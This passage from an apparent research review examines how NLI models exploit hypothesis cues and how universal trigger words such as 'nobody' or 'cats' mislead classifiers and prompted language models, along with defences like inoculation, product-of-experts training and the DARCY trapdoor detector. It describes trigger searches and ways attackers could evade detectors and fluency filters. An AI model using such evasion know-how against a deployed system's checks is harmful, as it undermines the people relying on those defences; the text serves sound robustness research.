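Removing the whole premise almost eliminates the contrast between the datasets. The six models with usable scores then have an R of 17–39 on MultiNLI and 15–37 on ANLI, and three of them, including GPT-4o, keep a larger share on ANLI. World knowledge is a likely reason. Two of ANLI's rounds use Wikipedia passages, and a model may know whether a claim about a named person or place is true without reading the passage. Removing the nouns also removes the names. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that models also used knowledge on BioASQ,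 a set of biomedical questions, where they kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance with no evidence to read. Part of the gap between MultiNLI and ANLI may therefore reflect how much each depends on nouns, not only how many cues each contains.

The results without a premise show that a language model *can* use hypothesis cues. OLMo 3 32B labels about 56% of MultiNLI hypotheses correctly without seeing the premise, slightly more than the classifier trained to do this. The 56% figure is calculated from the model's published scores.

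### Has the model seen the answers before?

A model might also do well on damaged pairs because its training data included the intact ones, which is plausible for MultiNLI because it has been online for years. OLMo's training text is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of it for 13-word sequences from the test pairs. They found matches for 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% in MultiNLI. If prior exposure explained the results, performance should have held up better on ANLI than on MultiNLI.

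They also compared pairs whose premises they had found with pairs whose premises they had not. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, not all in the same direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The search finds only exact copies and covers only OLMo.

It also looked for test pairs, but a model could learn the cues from MultiNLI's much larger *training* set. So the results are evidence against memorised answers as the main explanation, though they don't show where OLMo learned that "never" suggests contradiction.

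### New pairs, written with and without cues

The most direct evidence comes from 368 new pairs that none of the models can have seen, because the premises are from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most of the pairs, two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote the hypotheses in two styles. For the MultiNLI style, they followed that dataset's instructions and saw some of its training pairs. For the cue-free style, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

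Fourteen volunteers then labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only pairs for which every label matched the intended one and nobody had reported a problem. That left 168 MultiNLI-style pairs, 148 cue-free pairs and 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles. Negation words appear in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. The hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 65.5% on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 41.9% on the cue-free pairs.

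In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the MultiNLI style and the second for the cue-free style.

| Model | Accuracy, intact (%) | R without nouns | R with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 / 97.3 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 / 98.0 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 / 94.6 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 / 98.0 | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
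| GPT-4o | 98.2 / 94.6 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 / 96.6 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 / 93.2 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 / 93.9 | 50 / 42 | not tested |

With nouns removed, all eight models keep more of their performance on MultiNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on cue-free pairs (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs are kept (which removes function words, including most negations), the order reverses in all seven models tested. The reversal is the stronger evidence, because if the MultiNLI-style pairs were simply easier, the models should have held up better on them in both tests.

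The gaps for single models are less certain. With about 150 pairs in each group, sampling error alone could produce a difference of roughly 15 points in R, and DeepSeek's gap without nouns is only 4. The agreement among eight models is stronger evidence, though they were all tested on the same pairs, so they aren't eight independent tests. A comparison within the MultiNLI-style pairs supports the same conclusion. Without nouns, accuracy fell 11 to 28 points less on pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly than on the others, and the difference was reliable for seven of the eight models.

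Most of the new pairs had only one annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer.

### What the models do with intact sentences

Each language model labelled 93–98% of the intact cue-free pairs correctly, so the models can evidently draw the inference without the usual cues. The scores are somewhat inflated because the test left out pairs that had confused a volunteer, but a model that depended on cues could not have scored nearly as high.

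It is harder to tell whether the models use cues when meaning is also available. One indication is the gap in accuracy between easy pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, and hard pairs, which it gets wrong. On intact MultiNLI pairs, OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on the easy ones and 87.4% on the hard ones, a gap of about 6 points. In Gururangan and colleagues' test on the same dataset, the gap for DA, a 2016 design, was about 30 points. The two studies trained different classifiers, though their accuracy was nearly equal. If the gap reflects reliance on cues, OLMo relies on them far less than DA did.

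On damaged MultiNLI pairs, the evidence for cue use varies by model. For Qwen and both OLMo models, removing nouns lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones, while removing function words lowered it more on easy pairs. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern when nouns were removed, with easy pairs losing 9.2 points more than hard ones. Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. GPT-4o, Mistral and Grok did show the effect on the new MultiNLI-style pairs, so they can use the cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave open why the effect is missing for these models on MultiNLI, and they don't rule out that the hosted models have memorised the dataset.

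Grok 4.7 is also the only model that does not fit the contrast between MultiNLI and ANLI. It keeps 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, and with intact text it does better on ANLI. Reasoning before answering may make a model depend less on cues. But this is one model, tested on 400 pairs per dataset without the correction for answer preference, and on the new pairs it followed the same pattern as the other models.

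A more basic limitation for triggers is that the study removes words and adds none. A model that guesses from "not" when the nouns are missing may ignore a misplaced "not" when both sentences are complete. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used MultiNLI, whose strongest cues include "never" and "also". Many of SNLI's cues are nouns, such as "cats" and "vacation", so removing its nouns would delete much of what the triggers exploit. All the results come from English text and one prompt per task.

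### Language models also write the cues

Language models now produce training data as well as predictions. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on these hypotheses. The table shows the accuracy of a BERT classifier in per cent, with training data in rows and test data in columns.

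| Trained on | SNLI | Llama-2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

Labels are much easier to predict from the models' hypotheses alone than from the crowd workers'. Poor labelling doesn't explain this for GPT-4, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of its labels in a sample of 300, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. The cues also overlap with those in the crowd workers' hypotheses. A classifier trained only on SNLI scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%).

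GPT-4's sentences show patterns similar to those in human-written ones, but are more repetitive. GPT-4 used "outdoors" and "person" for entailments and added purposes and friends to make neutral sentences. It wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of the total.

Some of the giveaway words come from the example about the dogs in the instructions. "There" signals entailment in GPT-4's data and comes from "There are animals outdoors". "Catch" signals neutral in Llama-2's data and comes from "to catch a stick", while "couch" signals contradiction in Mistral's and comes from "sitting on a couch". This overlap makes it more plausible that the example also primed the crowd workers, as Gururangan and colleagues guessed.

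*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), apparently a longer version of the same study, reports the same classifier scores. In a small check of newer models, based on the 368 pairs, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick still produced many cues when they imitated MultiNLI, but far fewer when the instructions forbade such cues.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports a more reassuring result. Two language models with 27 billion parameters, given only the hypotheses, reached F1 scores of 21–29%, which the paper compares with 33.3% for guessing. But unlike Proebsting and Poliak's classifiers, these models were not trained to look for cues, so a trained classifier might still find patterns they missed. A model that answered "neutral" whenever it lacked a premise would also score below 33.3% if the paper averaged F1 over the three labels.

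A model that writes predictable hypotheses doesn't necessarily rely on the same patterns to classify hypotheses it didn't write. The practical risk is that a model later trained on this data could learn the cues.

### Adding a tautology to the prompt

The closest tests of added words on prompted models add a statement that is always true, an idea from Naik and colleagues. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ended each hypothesis in 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with one of six phrases containing a negative word, such as "and green is not red" or "and no square is a circle". They tried four kinds of prompt: a plain question, a question with three solved examples, a request to reason step by step, and both together. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent without and with the added phrase.

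| Prompt | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 85.6 / 54.3 | 76.2 / 53.1 | 56.7 / 39.8 |
| Three examples | 83.9 / 49.7 | 77.9 / 45.6 | 61.7 / 50.0 |
| Step by step | 81.3 / 58.3 | 72.7 / 65.2 | 64.7 / 51.5 |
| Examples and steps | 83.0 / 67.3 | 72.4 / 63.2 | 71.7 / 53.7 |

When asked a plain question, GPT-4 lost 31 points, about as much as the fine-tuned transformers lost in Aspillaga and colleagues' negation test. Asking it to reason cut the loss to 23 points, and adding examples of such reasoning cut it to 16. Gemini-Pro lost only 7.5 points when it reasoned step by step.

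GPT-4 also predicted contradiction more often when the phrases were added, which suggests that it was responding to the negative words. The older models in Naik and colleagues' study had mostly shifted to predicting neutral instead.

Some of GPT-4's lost accuracy may come from reasonable answers. One of the six phrases, "and history never change", isn't a tautology, so a careful reader could decide that the premise doesn't entail it. Another, "and nothing comes from nothing", is debatable. The two phrases affect a third of the entailments, so a model that answered "neutral" to all of those would lose at most about 11 points of accuracy. This explanation leaves most of GPT-4's loss unaccounted for and wouldn't justify any new contradiction predictions. Yuan and colleagues do not report having people label the altered pairs.

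Accuracy can also fall because the extra text distracts the model. In one case, Yuan and colleagues put several repetitions of "red is red" before the premise "Look, there's a legend here." The hypothesis was "See, there is a well known hero here." The model's written reasoning described the premise as a series of repetitions, took no account of the legend, and ended with the label neutral, although no word in the added text is linked to that label.

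When the repetitions were added at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis, seven of the eight models did worst with them at the start of one of the two sentences, which is where triggers go. GPT-4 did worst with them at the end of the hypothesis.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are best treated as historical. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) tested somewhat newer models on Naik and colleagues' stress tests, with eight labelled SNLI examples in the prompt. GPT-4o scored 78.3%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 84.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 80.5%. GPT-4o's score is about 3 points below the 81.5% that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured on intact MultiNLI pairs with a different prompt. Its average loss may therefore be small, but Honda and Oka report one pooled score for the stress tests, which could hide a much larger loss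 on the tautologies with negation.

They also added written explanations to the examples. When each example included an argument for every possible label, GPT-4o's stress-test score rose to 82.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's to 85.6%. But the method lowered accuracy on ordinary data for at least some models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro falling from 89.8% to 82.7% on SNLI.

### Shortcuts from the examples in a prompt

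A model can learn a shortcut from solved examples in its prompt, much as it does from training data. Yuan and colleagues found that three random MultiNLI examples made GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro more vulnerable to the added phrases, but GPT-3.5 less so. The effect was larger on HANS, where every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. On non-entailed pairs in the overlap test, the examples cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 83.8% to 38.7% and LLaMA2-70B's from 40.7% to 3.6%.

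Three examples are hardly enough to establish a link between overlap and entailment, so they more likely shifted the models towards answering "entailment" or brought out a tendency the models already had. LLaMA2-70B can't have answered "entailment" to everything, because its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs barely changed (57.7% and 57.8%). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that OLMo learned a new strategy from examples. Five examples without nouns helped it with noun-free pairs about as much as five intact examples did.

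### Trigger searches on prompt-based models

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, did search for triggers, but on smaller models and other tasks. Their classifiers treat each task as filling in a blank. For example, a film review appears next to "It was ___", and the label depends on whether the model gives "good" or "bad" the higher probability. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large this way, with only 16 examples per class for most tasks.

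The attacker in this setting never sees the finished classifier or its data. Xu and colleagues used Wikipedia text to search for short phrases that made the original RoBERTa fail to predict missing words. The phrases they found include "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send", which look like leftovers from web pages.

Xu and colleagues tested the phrases on six datasets covering sentiment, news topics, hate speech, fake news and fake reviews. The best set of five-token triggers changed 49.9% of correct predictions on average, compared with about 18% for random words. An attack counted as successful if any one of three triggers worked, which raises both figures. The same triggers changed about 41% of correct predictions in classifiers built on BERT-large, but they give no random-word figure for BERT.

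This weakness differs from the one in SNLI. The search never used the task's data, so the triggers can't reflect the habits of the people who wrote it. The triggers rely on what the model learned before fine-tuning, and they become less effective as the number of training examples grows. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers in the conventional way, a similar search did barely better against them than random words (about 9% against 7%). Prompted language models aren't fine-tuned for the task, so they might be more vulnerable to these triggers than BERT-style NLI models are. Nobody appears to have checked this on NLI.

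### The one-word test on current models

There appears to be no published test of how a current frontier model responds when a single trigger word is added to the start of NLI hypotheses. GPT-4's losses with tautologies show that added words could mislead a strong model in 2023, but those additions were whole clauses at the end of the sentence, and several generations of models have since replaced GPT-4. Neither those losses nor the experiments with missing nouns show how adding "nobody" or "cats" would affect a current model.

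The test would need only a few hundred SNLI pairs and a prompt. Adding "cats" to the front of neutral hypotheses would be more informative than adding "nobody" to the front of entailed ones, where the correct answer is in dispute. Other animal names of similar frequency could serve for comparison. A model that had not learned SNLI's associations between words and labels should treat "cats" like any of the others. If a model predicted "contradiction" more often with "cats" than with "horses", that would be good evidence that it had learned the association from the dataset or from text that imitates SNLI.

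## Can training or better data remove the weakness?

The most direct remedy is to train a model on the triggers themselves. Verma and Agarwal took the ELECTRA-small model they had attacked and trained it further on 6,000 SNLI examples. Half were unaltered, and half had a trigger in front of the hypothesis but kept their original labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after this training.

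| Gold label | No trigger, before | No trigger, after | Trigger, before | Trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.23 | 88.92 | 25.78 | 90.13 |
| Neutral | 86.70 | 84.81 | 25.76 | 87.53 |
| Contradiction | 91.06 | 91.16 | 83.63 | 91.96 |

The triggers no longer hurt the model's predictions, and the model lost only one or two points on ordinary entailment and neutral pairs. But the training and test triggers came from the same ESIM search, and Verma and Agarwal don't mention holding back any words for the test. They also didn't search for new triggers on the retrained model, or repeat the random-word test in which ELECTRA had lost 19 points on entailments.

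Oddly, the retrained model does better with triggers than without them on all three labels. The differences are small (0.8 to 2.7 points) and may be partly chance, but the triggers may also have become cues for the *right* label. Verma and Agarwal say they distributed the triggers uniformly, which could mean that each trigger appeared equally often with all three labels or only that each label had the same number of altered pairs. The first would have kept "cats" from becoming a cue. But if "cats" appeared only with neutral pairs, as it did in their attack, the model could have learned that it signals neutral. Putting "cats" in front of entailments would show whether this happened.

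The training could also have made the model worse at handling real negation, because it rewards the model for ignoring "nobody" in front of an entailed sentence. Accuracy on ordinary pairs wouldn't show this, because only one to three of the roughly one thousand contradictions in the test should contain "nobody". A separate test on sentences such as "Nobody is buying food" would be more informative.

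### What inoculation can show

The training method comes from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019), which presents it mainly as a way to diagnose a weakness. The researcher trains a model on a few examples from a test that it fails, then measures its accuracy on both that test and the original one. There are three main outcomes:

- Accuracy recovers on the difficult test and holds on the original. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind.
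- Accuracy changes on neither test. The weakness probably lies in the model, since it can't adapt even after seeing examples.
- Accuracy falls on the original test. The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because they contain different artefacts.

By this reasoning, ELECTRA's recovery points to a gap in SNLI rather than a limit of the model. Liu, Schwartz and Smith reached the same conclusion about the stress tests that add "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. After training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the number in MultiNLI's training set, ESIM recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost on each test. By contrast, neither ESIM nor DA improved much on misspelled words.

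Recovery doesn't prove that the model has learned the intended skill. ESIM also recovered fully on a test of numerical reasoning after 100 examples, though its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell substantially. Liu, Schwartz and Smith doubt that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and found that three simple rules score over 80% on this test. For instance, 35% of the test's hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. The tautology tests allow an even simpler shortcut, because every altered hypothesis ends with the same phrase, which the model can learn to ignore.

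Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, tested how far this kind of learning extends. They turned individual MultiNLI sentences into templates and generated hundreds of variants from each. In one example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years must have lasted more than 2, and can't have lasted less than 5. BERT learned from such examples but failed to generalise to other number ranges. It was also tested on the grammatical rule that "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". It struggled to extend this rule from simple sentences to complex ones unless the training set contained a wide variety of complex sentences.

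ELECTRA's recovery is therefore weak evidence that it would resist trigger words outside the training set. It may have learned to ignore only the particular triggers it was trained on, in which case new ones would still work. It may instead have learned to ignore any stray word at the start of a hypothesis, in which case the old triggers might work again elsewhere in the sentence. Training would have removed the weakness only if ELECTRA had learned to rely less on single words in general.

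The most demanding test would be to search the retrained model for new triggers, and the search would probably find some. Wallace and colleagues concluded that many effective triggers exist, and random sampling alone found "sisters". A developer could alternate between searching for triggers and training on them until the search stopped finding effective ones. There appears to be no published test of this on NLI.

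### Product-of-experts training

Training on triggers requires finding them first. Debiasing methods instead try to stop a model from learning the artefacts that give triggers their force. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, begin by training a deliberately limited model that can use only the artefact. For SNLI, this could be a hypothesis-only classifier. They then train the main model in combination with it:

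p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the main model's list of probabilities for the three labels, b is the limited model's list, and p̂ is the combined prediction. The formula, called a product of experts, multiplies the two probabilities for each label, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The training loss depends on p̂, but training changes only the main model, which makes predictions on its own after training.

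Suppose the correct label is contradiction and the hypothesis contains a strong cue for it:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only model, b | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Main model, p | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.360 |
| Combined prediction, p̂ | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The main model alone would have a loss of −ln 0.40, or about 0.92, while the combined prediction has a loss of −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. Training raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of that label. This is 0.60 for the main model alone but 0.08 for the combination, so the example has about an eighth of its usual influence.

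If the correct label were entailment instead, the combined prediction would give it a probability of 0.04. The loss would rise from 1.20 to 3.26, and the example would influence training more than usual. The main model therefore learns most from pairs whose hypotheses are misleading.

This should weaken the link between "nobody" and contradiction. Almost every SNLI hypothesis that starts with "nobody" is a contradiction, so most of these pairs would have little influence on training, while the few exceptions would have a lot. But the method can't distinguish a shortcut from a valid inference. "Nobody is sleeping" contradicts a caption about a sleeping man because of what "nobody" means, and the main model would learn less from that pair too.

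Clark and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to a trigger test. They put "0", "1" or "2" in front of every MultiNLI hypothesis. The number matched the label 80% of the time in training and was random in the test. All their ways of combining a limited model with the main model, which was similar to ESIM, worked well. However, the limited model's only input was the added number, so the researchers had specified exactly where the artefact was. They did not search for other words that might cause errors in the finished model.

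A harder version exposed a flaw in the simple product. The added number was useful in most training pairs but random in the rest, and a second token at the end of the hypothesis showed which. When the number was random, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the number indicated, whereas an unbiased model would assign about 33%. The main model had learned to cancel out the limited model's prediction. Clark and colleagues largely fixed this by multiplying log b by a learned value, g(x), which can fall to zero when the cue is unreliable. This raised the average to 34.5%.

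Other tests of the method use hard datasets, which may reveal little about triggers. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a weak general-purpose model as the limited one, so nobody has to identify the artefact in advance. This raised accuracy by 24 points on the non-entailed pairs in HANS and lowered it slightly on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. But HANS tests lexical overlap, which a fixed trigger can't create. For hypothesis cues, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) found that an ordinary BERT was only 4 points below the estimated upper limit on MultiNLI's hard examples. A debiasing method can therefore improve that score only slightly, even if a trigger search could still find damaging words.

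### A 2026 test on SNLI

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that this training had small effects on ELECTRA-small on the full SNLI dataset. Accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%. The share of test pairs that the model labelled the same way as a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

Lower agreement isn't always better, because a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. The ideal agreement rate is therefore the hypothesis-only model's own accuracy, which Mathew gives as 57.7% in some places and 45.80% in others. The higher number can't be right for this comparison. If the hypothesis-only model were right on 57.7% of pairs and the main model were wrong on only 10.9%, they would have to agree on at least 46.8% of pairs.

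With the lower number, the debiased model's agreement is close to ideal. But hypothesis-only classifiers in earlier studies scored 67% to 69% on SNLI, so one that scores 45.80% misses many of the cues in the hypotheses. The main model could still rely on the missed cues without raising the agreement figure.

Despite its title, the study doesn't multiply the two models' predictions. It gives each training example a weight of

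w = 1 / (c^λ + ε)

where c is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label, λ is 1.5 and ε is presumably a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weights are then rescaled to average 1. An example therefore counts for less whenever the hypothesis-only model is confident, even if it is confidently wrong. A true product of experts would give extra influence to an entailed hypothesis that contains "no", while this formula reduces it.

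The reported weights don't fit the formula either. Mathew gives a weight of 2.74 for an example with a confidence of 0.38 and 0.27 for one with a confidence of 0.91. The first weight is about ten times the second, but the formula would make it less than four times as large. Mathew also labels the comparison of different values of λ as simulated, so it isn't evidence that 1.5 is the best value.

The result most relevant to triggers comes from 150 SNLI test pairs that contain a negation and have high lexical overlap. The reweighted model scored 82.7% on these pairs and the ordinary model 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs. Mathew did not test either model against triggers.

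### Making the model account for the premise

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, changed the goal of training. A standard NLI model learns to predict the label from both sentences, and it can often succeed by using only the hypothesis. They wanted the model to account for the *premise*, given the hypothesis and the label. If P is the premise, H the hypothesis and y the label, Bayes' rule gives

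log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) − log p(y | H) + log p(P | H)

They treat the last term as a constant. The first term on the right is the usual training goal, and the second subtracts how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label. A model can't do well on the combined goal by learning that "cats" signals contradiction.

They approximated the goal in two ways. One method trains a classifier to predict the label from the main model's internal representation of the hypothesis, and trains the main model to make that classifier fail. The other replaces some premises with random ones and trains the main model not to predict the original label from the mismatched pair.

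In an artificial dataset, each premise was a single letter and entailed a hypothesis if the hypothesis began with the same letter. Every entailed hypothesis in the training set also ended in "c", but no test hypothesis did. An ordinary model learned to rely on the "c" and scored 50% on the test, while both methods could reach 100% with strong enough settings. The "c" resembles a trigger, but the test only removed it from entailed hypotheses, whereas a trigger attack would add it to hypotheses that don't follow from the premise.

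Belinkov and colleagues also ran tests on real data, though none used triggers. They trained InferSent, a recurrent network, on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets. The extra classifier improved accuracy on nine, but by less than two points on eight of them. On SNLI's hard examples, which should have fewer useful cues, accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Random premises produced much larger gains on some datasets, including 31 points on SICK, but they raised accuracy on only five of the 12 and lowered it by 12 points on SNLI's hard examples. The settings that worked best for one dataset lowered accuracy on SNLI itself by almost 50 points.

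In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues combined a similar extra classifier with their list of giveaway words and phrases. They focused the classifier on pairs containing these cues and gave the other pairs more weight when training the main model. Their "hard" test pairs are those in which every strong cue points to the wrong label, so they are closer to hypotheses with a trigger than the hard examples in other studies are. The table gives InferSent's accuracy on SNLI in per cent.

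| Training | All pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| Extra classifier | 81.6 | 92.5 | 59.9 |
| Extra classifier, cue list and adjusted weights | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 |

The full method reduced the gap between easy and hard pairs from 38 points to 11. More than two-thirds of that reduction came from a 19-point drop on the easy pairs. Some drop is natural, since the cues had been helping the model there, but a model that replaced the cues with better reasoning wouldn't have lost that much. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on these existing pairs, without adding words or searching for triggers.

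### Deleting examples and balancing words

Another option is to remove the artefacts from the training set. Liu and colleagues deleted examples whose hypotheses contained a word or short pattern that appeared with one label more often than a chosen threshold. To separate the effect of removing cues from the effect of having less data, they also trained models on random samples of the same size. The next table shows ESIM's accuracy on SNLI in per cent.

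| Training set | Share of SNLI kept | All pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 |
| Cues above 80% removed | 67.4 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 70.9 |
| Random sample | 67.4 | 86.9 | 97.3 | 67.9 |
| Cues above 50% removed | 4.0 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| Random sample | 4.0 | 76.8 | 94.6 | 48.9 |

The mild filter raised accuracy on hard pairs by 2.7 points even though it discarded a third of the data. The strict filter left only about 22,000 examples. A model trained on them did better on the hard pairs than one trained on a random sample of the same size, but much worse than one trained on the full set. On MultiNLI, where the cues are weaker, the best filter raised accuracy on hard pairs by only 0.8 points. The researchers did not test the filtered models against triggers.

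Deleting examples can also create new artefacts, as Gururangan and colleagues warned. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain "no", and 958 of them are contradictions. Deleting those 958 would leave only the 42 entailment and neutral examples. "No" would then signal that a hypothesis is *not* a contradiction, and a model could start to misread genuine denials. Deleting all 1,000 would avoid this problem but leave the model with no examples from which to learn how "no" works in NLI.

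Their other concern was that deletion could remove useful knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. Liu and colleagues reply to both points that they mostly remove longer patterns, such as "There are no", and keep other uses of the same words. This only partly answers the concerns, because one of Liu and colleagues' own examples lists the single word "no" as a cue for contradiction at 82.7%, above the threshold for their mild filter.

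A less destructive approach would make each word equally common under all three labels. If 997 of 1,000 hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions, deleting the excess would leave only a handful of examples, while keeping them all would require writing nearly 2,000 new entailment and neutral pairs. An entailment such as "Nobody is on the beach" needs a caption about an empty beach, but most SNLI captions describe people.

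Adding sentences to balance "nobody" across the labels could unbalance "beach", because every new sentence also contains other words. Even if every single word were perfectly balanced, phrases could still be skewed. For example, "tall" and "human" might each be equally common under all three labels while "tall human" appeared almost entirely in neutral hypotheses.

Pairing every hypothesis with three premises, one for each label, would solve these problems together, because no word, phrase or sentence length in the hypothesis could then predict the label. Srikanth and Rudinger edited premises in this way, but they wrote only 300 examples and did not use them for training. Doing this for SNLI would require about 1.1 million new premises, and some hypotheses might not have a natural premise for every label. Collecting hypotheses that fool existing models, as ANLI did, is more practical but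 only weakens the cues.

Even a fully balanced dataset wouldn't guarantee resistance to triggers. As Eisenstein's example of "isn't" shows, a word can be balanced across labels and still change the meaning of a sentence. A model trained on balanced data should learn that the effect of "nobody" depends on the premise. But it would still have no examples of "nobody" added in front of a complete sentence, and even people may disagree about how to interpret the result. No published study appears to have tested triggers on a model trained on fully balanced NLI data.

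### Detecting triggers

A developer could also leave the artefacts in place and try to catch altered inputs. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, borrow the idea of a honeypot from computer security, where a defender sets up an attractive target to expose attackers. Their system, DARCY, works in three steps:

1. It chooses one or more words, called trapdoors, for each label. In one example, "queen gambit" is the trapdoor for positive reviews.
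2. It puts the trapdoor in front of examples with other labels, gives these copies the trapdoor's label, and trains the model on them along with the ordinary data. The model thus learns an unusually strong trigger that the defender has chosen.
3. It trains a second classifier to recognise altered inputs from the output of the model's last layer.

An attacker who searches for a trigger should then find the trapdoor or something with a similar effect. The detector doesn't rely on exact words, so it can catch both.

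Unlike the retraining and debiasing studies, Le and colleagues ran new trigger searches on the protected models. They used four datasets covering sentiment, subjectivity and news topics, but not NLI. In most cases, DARCY detected up to 99% of attacks while flagging fewer than 2% of ordinary inputs. Its performance against more capable attackers depended on what they knew:

- When the attacker avoided the 20 best candidate words at each step, five trapdoors per label caught 85% to 100% of attacks, with false alarms on 0.1% to 9.3% of ordinary inputs. A single trapdoor was much less reliable, and in one test with BERT it caught only 1.6% of attacks.
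- When the attacker knew about the trapdoors and built a copy of the detector, detection fell almost to zero with one trapdoor per label. With ten or more, it stayed above 98%.
- When the attacker had the detector itself, detection fell sharply however many trapdoors there were.

*Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) presents a later attack intended to evade the system.

SNLI may also be difficult for this approach. Le and colleagues compared DARCY with a simpler defence that attacks its own model several times and trains a detector on the triggers it finds. The simpler defence did worse on SST, a collection of film-review sentences, and they attribute this to the larger number of artefacts in that dataset. SNLI has many strong artefacts too, so a search on a protected SNLI model might find "nobody" or "cats" before the trapdoor, and the detector might not recognise them.

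When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary inputs will raise about 21 alarms per 1,000 inputs, and only about one will be genuine. A defender could reduce this problem by checking whether many flagged inputs share a word, since attackers reuse a universal trigger across inputs. But an attacker with a list of effective words could switch between them.

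A fluency check would be simpler. A language model could estimate how probable each hypothesis is with and without its first word, and flag those that become much more probable without it. This should easily catch "Nobody There are animals outdoors". The trigger is also a larger part of a short SNLI hypothesis than of a long document. When Le and colleagues added three-word triggers to news articles, readers' average readability scores, out of 10, fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word articles and rose slightly for 50-word ones.

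Checking whether a text's first few words change its meaning is a poor substitute. Le and colleagues tested such a detector, built on a text-similarity model, on film reviews with BERT. It caught 64% of attacks but also flagged 55% of ordinary reviews.

Fluency filters can also miss triggers that read like English, such as Song and colleagues' "he was jailed". A filter strict enough to reject most of these would probably reject some ordinary text too, since the people in their study didn't call all the unaltered texts natural. No published study appears to have tested a fluency filter against triggers on NLI.

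An attacker could also work a trigger word into the sentence. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick that looks like two cats" is odd but grammatical, and still neutral. A fluency filter might well accept it, and a model that has learned to associate "cats" with contradiction could still mislabel it.
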